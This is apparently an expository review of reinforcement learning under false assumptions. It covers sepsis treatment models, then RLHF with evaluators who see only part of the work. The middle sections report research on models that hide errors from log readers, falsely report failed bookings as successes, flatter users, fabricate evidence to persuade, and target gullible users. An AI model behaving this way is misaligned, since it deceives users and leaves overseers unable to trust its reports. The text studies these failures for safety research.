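Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, used a similar sepsis model, also with 750 clusters and four-hour steps. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero and so counted in the evaluation. Those patients stayed for 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Short stays dominate because they give doctors and the policy fewer chances to disagree. If the two agree on 60 per cent of decisions,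 they agree throughout 22 per cent of three-step stays but only 0.13 per cent of 13-step stays. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients counted.

The AI Clinician itself had a far larger test set and a softened policy, so these figures do not describe it. Its developers later reported that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, doctors had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less, so a single match there multiplies a patient's weight by about 20 or more.

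### The policy of giving no treatment

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to an odd result in the original paper. The developers had built 500 versions of their model and, for comparison, estimated the value of never giving fluids or vasopressors. In most versions, this policy scored higher than the doctors' treatment.

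In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the estimate for the no-treatment policy excludes everyone who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy could not have this bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

The reply explains the odd result but doesn't remove the concern. Importance weighting is supposed to correct for the difference between treated and untreated patients by giving extra weight to untreated patients in bad states. It failed here, either because the data contained too few such patients or because the states did not capture how sick patients were. Either problem can also distort the estimate for a policy that does recommend treatment.

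The original paper also offered as evidence a graph in which patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's advice had the lowest mortality. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same kind of graph for their own model, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. All three graphs had a similar shape, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most dose levels a policy could recommend were tiny compared with the largest doses doctors gave, so patients far from the recommended dose were usually very sick patients on very large doses. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another weakness in their graph. It averages over the whole stay, so someone who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

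### Causes missing from the record

A doctor may notice mottled skin or confusion that isn't recorded in the database. If such a sign affects both the choice of treatment and the patient's chance of survival, it is a *confounder*, and a program trained without it may learn that a helpful treatment is harmful, or the reverse.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half are sicker than the records show. Doctors recognize most of the sicker patients and treat them. In this example, treatment saves lives in both groups:

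| Patients | Treated | Deaths if treated | Untreated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Less sick | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The program has only the bottom row to work from, in which treatment appears to raise mortality from 18 to 33 per cent. It would therefore recommend treating nobody and predict 180 deaths per 1,000 patients. In fact, 300 would die, compared with 255 under the doctors' decisions and 225 if everyone were treated.

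With more patients, the program would only estimate the wrong answer more precisely. Importance weighting doesn't help either. According to the records, doctors treat half of these patients, so each untreated patient gets a weight of 2 and the estimated mortality is still 18 per cent. Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical test can confirm that a dataset contains every confounder, so researchers have to ask people who know the disease what might be missing.

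Researchers can measure a policy's true effect by running it in a simulator. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a simple sepsis simulator by Oberst and Sontag, who hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program. Off-policy estimates overstated the learned policy's performance, which was poor when they ran it in the simulator. This is direct evidence that a hidden cause can distort both the learned policy and its evaluation, although it does not show how large the error is in real records.

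Another hidden cause is the decision to stop trying to save a patient. The AI Clinician's developers removed patients whose doctors had stopped their vasopressors and who then died within 24 hours of the end of their data. This rule can miss other such decisions, such as when doctors and a family agree never to start the drug. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) list outcomes shaped by earlier decisions among the field's unsolved data problems. They also criticize models that treat every death from sepsis as a failure of treatment, since for some patients such a death is the natural end of life.

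A program can go wrong in a similar way when an action is missing from the data. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had been treated aggressively and many had died, so the program rated the untried alternative more highly. The AI Clinician's rule against rare transitions partly protects against this mistake, but not against confounding in common treatments.

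### Lost history and four-hour averages

The AI Clinician's variables included fluid balance and doses received, so its states contained some treatment history, but clustering discarded much of the detail. A recovering patient and a deteriorating one can fall into the same cluster and receive the same recommendation, which is an example of the problem of look-alike states. Jeter and colleagues objected that such a model cannot represent trends.

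The recommended treatments also depend heavily on how patients are clustered. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 clusters five times, changing only the algorithm's random starting point. The treatments recommended by the later four runs agreed with those of the first only 26 per cent of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14 per cent. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* found that policies learned by a neural network, without clusters, can also change substantially with the input variables, time step, reward or random seed. At most one of several conflicting recommendations for a patient can be the best, and it isn't possible to tell which from the records.

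Komorowski and colleagues defended their transition model by generating 2.5 million artificial patient histories. Simulated mortality under the doctors' policy was 22.47 per cent, compared with an actual 22.5 per cent. But a model can reproduce average mortality under the usual treatment and still be wrong about what a different treatment would do. In the example above, for instance, the pooled figures correctly give the doctors' 255 deaths.

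Averaging measurements over four-hour steps hides rapid changes. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 75 mmHg for three hours, then 50 for one hour until a vasopressor restores it. The four-hour average is about 69, above the usual target of 65, so the record shows a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor. Jeter and colleagues warned that a program could learn from such records to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

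They also built their own version of the system with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. For one patient whose blood pressure stayed too low for hours, it recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues rejected this as a single hand-picked case from a different model trained on a different group of patients. The objection is fair, and the case shows only that this general approach can produce a dangerous recommendation. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that their own four-hour steps were "quite coarse", and described them as a compromise between available data and the ability to model sudden changes.

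Sun and Tang later compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Results varied with the learning method, but one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable scores overall when the program used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour. These scores came from importance weighting, so they have the weaknesses described above. In a simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) found that policies trained on regular time steps adapt poorly when the actual intervals between decisions vary. Standard retrospective evaluation could not detect this problem, because researchers had cut the test data into the same regular steps.

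### Other hospitals and later years

The AI Clinician learned one set of transition probabilities from more than a decade of care in Boston. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn that a learned policy may not work in another hospital, or in the same one a year later if treatment standards shift. Three of the AI Clinician's five developers co-wrote those guidelines.

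The developers made a serious attempt to address this by testing the policy on a second database, but they had to exclude 331 of its 459 intensive care units because of incomplete records, and the rest may not be typical. Jeter and colleagues also noticed that giving up to 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended was associated with almost double the mortality in Boston but no increase elsewhere. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test set was small and noisy, and that clinical research had not settled whether restricting fluids is harmful. Both explanations are plausible, and the gap could also come from confounding that differs between hospitals, so it isn't clear evidence that the effect of fluids had changed.

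It is also unclear whether the system would work in another department. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* that crucial decisions about sepsis happen in emergency departments, where the records may not be adequate for this kind of model.

### Models with more history

Later systems replaced the clusters with neural networks that summarize a patient's history. Sun and Tang treated sepsis as a POMDP and used a GRU, a recurrent network that learns to predict the next observation from all previous observations and treatments. In *Leashing heterogeneous sepsis with phenotype-informed decision support modeling*, Yoon and Shah (2026) describe a system by Hilders and colleagues that combines another type of recurrent network with reinforcement learning.

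A memory of this kind can distinguish a recovering patient from a deteriorating one if the record shows how they differ. It can't recover an unrecorded symptom unless the symptom can be inferred from recorded measurements. Sun and Tang state that they assume their learned summary contains everything relevant in the patient's history.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a transformer that was trained on 21,065 patients and also takes earlier treatments into account. For each new case, it finds the 100 most similar cases and recommends the treatment with the lowest mortality among them. With 12 possible treatments, that is about eight cases per treatment. If every treatment had a true mortality of 20 per cent, a group of eight would have a 17 per cent chance of containing no deaths,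 so the recommended treatment may have the lowest mortality only by chance.

On 6,928 other patients, the estimated value of the model's policy was 2.97 points higher than the doctors', with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.22 to 4.61. In patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, it was 2.98 points lower than the doctors'. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the drop compared with simpler cases was statistically significant. The average therefore hid weaker performance in the cases where doctors are most likely to want advice.

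### Tests with doctors

Weak advice harms a patient only if someone follows it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied how clinicians respond to recommendations from a model based on the AI Clinician. Sivaraman and colleagues went further and measured the quality of the resulting decisions. They gave 228 American critical-care physicians written descriptions of up to six complex cases, for which five specialists had already rated every possible treatment.

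Without advice, the physicians chose a top-rated treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. Those who saw a single recommendation did so 56.3 per cent of the time, although they would have done so only 31.8 per cent of the time if they had always followed it. Many chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better. The experiment shows that physicians can compensate for weak advice, but it does not show that the advice helps them, because the improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant.

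The format of the advice also affected physicians' choices. Another group saw a list of treatments to avoid and chose a top-rated treatment only 42.9 per cent of the time. When this advice was poor, they picked the listed treatments in 4.1 per cent of decisions, compared with 15.5 per cent for unaided physicians, so the warnings led some of them to avoid good options.

The physicians in the study made decisions about written cases, typically in less than two minutes each. On a ward, they would have more information but also more distractions, and after months of use they might check the advice less carefully, as Uber's test operator stopped watching the road.

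None of these studies used a model's recommendations to treat a patient. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly, and in October 2026 Sivaraman and colleagues still considered it unclear whether such systems would improve decisions in practice. The evidence indicates that some recommendations are untrustworthy and that the usual evaluations can miss this, but it does not show that any of these systems has harmed a patient.

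## Training language models on human judgements made with partial information

The AI Clinician's designers could base its reward on records of whether the patient was alive after 90 days. Developers of language models rarely have a comparable record for an essay or a piece of advice, so they ask people which answers are better. The problem of hidden state then falls on the judge rather than the agent. For example, a model that has run fifty commands has the full record of them, while the person rating its work may see only a short final message.

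### How comparisons become a reward

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has three steps:

1. People look at two outputs for the same task and choose the better one.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a separate network that gives each output a score, so that its scores predict people's choices.
3. They train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce outputs with higher scores.

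The second step needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is:

> Pr(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β [G(A) − G(B)]))

G(A) is the total reward of everything that happened in A, by the evaluator's own standards, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better output. With β = 1, an evaluator picks the better output 73 per cent of the time when it is better by one point, and 88 per cent of the time when it is better by two points.

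A larger difference always gives a higher percentage, so the formula can also be used to calculate the difference from the percentage. If people prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, A is better by one point. Enough comparisons give the difference between any two outputs, and therefore every total up to a constant. Adding the same constant to every total doesn't change which policy is best, so unlimited comparisons identify the best policy if evaluators see everything and choose by this formula. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) takes this result from earlier work by Joar Skalse and others.

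### Work that looks better than it is

Lang and colleagues then drop the assumption that evaluators see everything. Their evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and compares the expected totals under that belief. The developers still use the standard formula, so they treat a judgement of the log as a judgement of the work. Training then maximizes how good the work looks on average, which Lang and colleagues call J_obs, instead of its true average value, J.

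The two can differ in either direction. A policy's *overestimation error* is the average amount by which its work looks better than it is, counting zero whenever it doesn't. Its *underestimation error* is the same for work that looks worse than it is. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
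- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower underestimation error but a lower J.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Overjustification can even make the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, when 15 minutes would have been enough and left the rest for planning.

Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Take a policy that maximizes J_obs but not J, and compare it with one that maximizes J but not J_obs. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a simple identity:

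> J_obs = J + overestimation error − underestimation error

The first policy looks better than the second but is worse, so the two error terms must add more to the first policy's apparent value. Either its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification. The theorem doesn't apply when the best-looking policy is also the best one, so it doesn't show how common these failures are.

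### An installation with a hidden error

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. The driver is worth 1 point, and a working CUDA installation is worth 10 more. The agent loses 5 points for a failed attempt, or 6 if it hides the failure. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time.

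A visible failure gives a total of −4 and a hidden one −5. But after a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the agent had stopped there with a total of 1. An evaluator who considers the two explanations equally likely values this log at −2. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the actual total by one point but raises the evaluator's estimate by two.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value (J) | Apparent value (J_obs) |
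|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF selects the second row, which is deceptive inflation. It would select honest logging if the evaluator thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 5/6. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated choices, the agents' behaviour switched at exactly that threshold.

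Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help, however. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the driver and earn 1. An evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. Trying CUDA with the error messages on has a true value of −2.5, which the evaluator judges correctly, so RLHF selects that instead. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail because a visible failure looks better to the evaluator than a silent log, which is an example of overjustification.

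### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If developers know what the evaluator believes after each possible log, they can put that belief into the choice formula and fit the true rewards. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where standard RLHF had failed. The corrected method found the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

It failed in the 50 per cent case above. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so we can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from people's choices. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, rewards of 12 for success with errors suppressed and 8 for success without suppression fit people's choices just as well as the true rewards of 10 for each, however many comparisons we collect. With those false rewards, hiding errors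 is worth 4.0 and logging them 2.5, so the agent would still hide them.

Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons leave the true totals undetermined when some change to the rewards alters the totals but has an expected effect of zero whatever the evaluator observes. In a second example, with Python and the NumPy package, no such change exists. One log is still ambiguous, but the other logs determine the value of each step and therefore the totals, which are sums of those values. When the totals are determined, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred totals.

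The greater difficulty is knowing what the evaluator believes. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a complete belief about a system whose logs run to thousands of lines. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simpler option for some cases, which is to fit the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. The reward model then can't link the evaluator's judgement to events the evaluator never observed, and in theory it might still generalize to complete records.

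### Wrong answers that convince people

People can also miss information that is in front of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to check a model's answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Ten programming students had ten minutes to check a program. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct:

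| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs after it was trained, although the outputs were barely more accurate. The students checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Those programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's full set of tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's program.

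In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later reviewed the code behind the reading results and found that the reward models never received the story. The language model received only its opening, which in about 87 per cent of cases was not enough to determine the answer. Because neither network could learn which answers were correct, the main way to raise the score was to make answers sound correct. When they repeated the general-preference experiment with a newer model and the full text, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and they no longer saw the score rise at the expense of accuracy.

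They did not repeat the human study and retrained only one of the three setups. The increases in the table were measured in real people, but the two for reading come from training with an extreme lack of information. They support the mechanism Lang and colleagues describe but are little evidence of how large the effect would be in a well-built system. The programming setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a milder fault.

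### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated shop in which the customer sees only prices, while the AI assistant has a table of product features. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. When the table showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, training raised the share of answers claiming it had the feature from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. When the table left the feature blank, the share rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent.

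Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model treated as true, using the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training changed these estimates much less than it changed the model's claims to the customer. It mainly weakened the link between the two, as we would expect when the reward depends on the customer's impression.

People may also reward a false answer because they like it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define *sycophancy* as agreement with a user's false belief. In the idealized form of RLHF they study, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Training then raises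 agreement to 40 per cent if β = 1 and to 65 per cent if β = 2.

Training amplifies a bias already in the comparisons. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, reward models often favoured agreement on some prompts, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. This cause is separate from hidden information, because an evaluator with every relevant fact may still prefer flattery.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward that did not depend on truth at all. The models played prosecutor in historical London trials and were supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence. A second model played the juror, and the main reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Against a sceptical juror, the smaller prosecutor, Qwen3-4B, achieved an average rise of 0.49 before training and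 0.86 after 100 training steps. Fabricated claims increased from about one per trial to more than six.

Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. Some of the fabrication was error rather than deception. As training continued, the models' fabrications became more obvious, yet the models became worse at recognizing them, even when asked outside the role of prosecutor.

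Developers do not normally reward persuasion this directly, and all these training experiments used small models. Wei and colleagues cite a business simulation in which Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, used misaligned tactics to get lower prices from suppliers. The simulation shows that stronger systems can behave this way, but not that human feedback caused the behaviour.

### Preferences that the system can change

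RLHF also assumes stationarity, because it fits one reward function and treats it as permanent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when a system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. The paper extends the MDP with a variable θ for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

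In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates this and rates it at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, ten exposures total −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. By this measure, converting Bob is the best policy whenever the task lasts more than two steps. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks have roughly this objective.

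A designer could instead judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. That protects him if he starts out hating conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, the best policy is to keep him a believer, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others.

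The delivery cart's designers could fix a false assumption of stationarity by adding the school's hours to the state. Adding θ to the state also lets a system predict how Bob will change, but it doesn't settle whether the earlier or the later Bob should decide what counts as good. Predicting the change accurately would even make the system better at converting him.

### Training on users' own ratings

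In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error, just as the log reader could not see the hidden CUDA failure. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to report a successful booking.

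In another task, users discussed harmful habits with a therapy chatbot. Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the users gullible enough to reward the chatbot for encouraging those habits. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their habits, but gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change, because those tests did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

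One task came closer to changing what users want. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic.

All the users were simulated, and conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues extended the planning horizon to as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training finds weaknesses in people's ratings, but weak evidence for the slow reshaping of preferences that Carroll and colleagues describe.

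### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

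The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because they can favour agreeable answers. In the first statement, OpenAI also wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

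Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the kind of approval that the new reward had trained the model to win. People can say whether they like a flattering answer as soon as they read it, before they can know whether acting on it will turn out well.

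OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and reported no tests that removed the changes one at a time. Its account supports a link between user ratings and sycophancy but doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's lasting preferences, since three days would hardly have been long enough to measure that.

### The cost of attention

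Developers train on judgements made with partial information largely because of cost and commercial interest, and the hardness theorems explain little of the practice. Wen and colleagues write that careful, untimed judgements by experts are too expensive for large-scale training, so developers use quick judgements and then a reward model that imitates them. Judging 100,000 comparisons takes 5,000 hours at three minutes each, but 100,000 hours at an hour each, or about 50 people working full time for a year. Users' ratings cost nothing, and Williams and colleagues note that optimizing for user satisfaction also suits companies' commercial interests.

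Computing limits sometimes matter. Each of Chandna and colleagues' runs with full stories used eight high-end processors for about three days. The older model in the original study could read at most 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable. But the setup allowed only 482 tokens, so the model's limit does not explain most of the missing text.

A full belief model would also be enormous if it listed every possible log and every possible explanation for each one. Even with unlimited computing power, developers would have to find out what their evaluators believe, and someone would have to decide which of Bob's preferences should count.

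### Evaluators with more information

If evaluators judge poorly because they see too little, showing them more should help, and several experiments support this. Chandna and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by running their improved setup both with the full story text and with the text cut as in the original study. Accuracy was above 70 per cent with the full text but close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing with the cut text, and the information available was the main difference between the two runs. Wen and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on true correctness gave more correct answers, and that its wrong answers misled people far less often.

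*RLHS* (2025) asks evaluators to rate advice only after they have seen a simulation of what happens when the user acts on it. In three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, this produced significantly more real benefit for users than immediate ratings did, and satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on simulating the consequences accurately, which is harder when they unfold over many stages.

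Closer inspection doesn't have to cover every case. In the CUDA example, a hidden failure appears to be worth −2 and a visible one −4. If someone checks the machine after a share q of silent logs and finds the true value of −5, a hidden failure scores −2 − 3q on average. Hiding a failure then scores worse than showing it only when q is above two-thirds. But if the developers also subtract 30 points for every hidden failure they find, checking slightly more than 6 per cent of silent logs is enough. The calculation assumes that a check always reveals the failure.

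AI assistance is cheaper than human checking, but the results are mixed. Wei and colleagues found that training their prosecutors to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. Combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misconduct worked better. With this combination, the small models balanced persuasiveness and honesty about as well as the much larger GPT-5.5.

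Williams and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often failed to recognize this as harmful.

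## Methods that relax the assumptions, and what they assume in turn

When a designer knows that an assumption is false, the agent can plan with a belief about the current state, remember its past, prepare for the worst case or avoid actions that a safety model rates as dangerous. The designer can also watch for signs of trouble, or keep the system out of places where the assumption fails. Each method makes its own assumption, usually about a model, a dataset or a fallback action.

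### Planning with sampled states

The hardness theorems rule out a fast planner that is always nearly optimal, but not one that usually does well. In 2010, Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced POMCP, which plans by simulating possible futures:

1. The program represents its belief by a set of *particles*, each a complete guess at the hidden state. If 3 per cent of the particles have a person behind the van, the belief that someone is there is 3 per cent.
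2. It picks a particle at random and simulates a future from it. In situations it has already simulated, it chooses the action with the best average result so far, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Beyond those situations it acts at random.
3. It adds the total reward to the averages for the actions it chose, and repeats until time runs out.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest average. When the real observation arrives, the program keeps the simulated states that came with the same observation, and these become the new particles.

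Sampling makes very large problems manageable. Silver and Veness ran POMCP on Battleship, with about 10¹⁸ states, and on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶, in which the player sees only part of the maze. In Pac-Man, POMCP averaged 260 points without expert hints, against 130 for a method that simulated random futures but did not build a search tree. On a simulated Mars rover task with 247,808 states, POMCP searched for four seconds and matched the performance of a leading planner that had computed for about 1,000 seconds in advance.

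POMCP's choices converge to the best ones as the number of simulations grows. This is consistent with the hardness theorems because the number needed may be astronomically large. *POrTAL* (2025) notes that the search also takes more effort when the robot has more actions to choose from.

In *Think Fast and Far*, Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a planner for longer tasks, which samples whole paths instead of single actions. They compared it with POMCP in a simulated maze that takes at least 100 steps to cross. Each planner had one second per decision. POMCP never reached the goal in 30 runs, while the new planner succeeded in 80 to 90 per cent. On the hardest task, rearranging objects on a shelf, the new planner needed about nine seconds per decision to succeed in 70 per cent of runs. The planner penalizes departures from its sampled paths, so it works well only if those paths include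 good ones.

Liang and colleagues also tested their planner on a physical robot, which had to cross a laboratory without knowing the exact position of a pedestrian walking across its route. The new planner consistently steered the robot behind the pedestrian. A planner that ignored uncertainty drove the robot straight ahead and bumped into the pedestrian, and a version of POMCP took a long detour and ran into tables. They ran only a few trials, with one pedestrian walking at a roughly constant speed, which is a much easier setting than a busy street.

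All these planners depend on their simulators. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) points out that the guarantees for POMCP and similar methods assume the model is known exactly. If the cart's simulator never puts a person behind a parked van, the planner will never simulate hitting someone there, even if a faster computer lets it run more simulations.

Even with a correct simulator, the planner can miss a rare danger. If the probability of a hidden person is 0.1 per cent and the cart uses 500 particles, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of them includes the person. In that case, the planner treats the risk as zero. With 5,000 particles, the chance of missing the person falls to 0.7 per cent.

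The program can also run out of particles when the real observation matches none of the simulated ones. This happened to POMCP in the experiments in *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), which supplied the true belief each time so that the program could continue, but nobody can do that for a cart on the street. Silver and Veness added randomly altered particles, for example by moving a ghost to another part of the maze, but someone has to know which alterations are plausible.

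Learning the model while acting reduces the need for an accurate model in advance. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2017), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, extended POMCP to do this because accurate models are difficult to build. The designer still has to specify all the possible states, actions and observations. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) notes that this requirement limits POMDPs to "closed-domain" problems.

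Learned models introduce their own errors. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated the reward it would receive, by about 2.1 points when planning 10 steps ahead and 2.5 points at 30 steps. The paper attributes this mainly to how it estimates rewards beyond the planned steps.

### Policies with memory

A policy with memory needs no explicit model of the hidden state. For example, Lee and colleagues' walking robot inferred the shape of the ground from its leg movements, after teacher-student training in a simulator. Running such a policy takes little computation, because most of the computation happens during training.

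The network learns what tended to follow each history in its training data. Suppose people were at the crossing on 10 per cent of training approaches. After two clear looks with independent errors, a well-trained network acts as if the risk were 1.0 per cent, even near the new school, where it is 3.7 per cent. An engineer can change the 10 per cent to 30 in a planner with an explicit belief, but has to retrain the network because it doesn't store that number in any one place.

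Some histories are unlike any in the training data. Suppose every training run lasted one minute, and the cart now waits ten minutes behind a fallen tree. The network's memory has gone through ten times as many updates as in any training run, and training did not determine what it should contain after that many. The network still outputs an action, whereas a particle planner at least runs out of particles when something happens that its simulator rules out.

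Engineers try to prevent this by varying the simulator widely during training. Jeen and colleagues' recurrent agents did at least as well as memoryless ones, even in conditions somewhat outside the training range. But engineers can only vary the conditions they think of.

### Preparing for the worst case

When a designer is unsure of the transition probabilities, a *robust MDP* can find the policy with the best worst case:

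> max over π of min over P in U of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, P is a transition model, E is the expected value when the agent follows π in a world described by P, and U is the *uncertainty set*, the set of all models the designer considers possible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats this as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent, usually called nature, chooses the worst model for that policy.

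Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, argue that ordinary MDP solutions are of limited practical use because they are sensitive to estimated probabilities. In a 2010 version of the paper, they build the uncertainty set U from past observations so that it contains the true model with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. With at least that probability, the policy does no worse than its calculated worst case.

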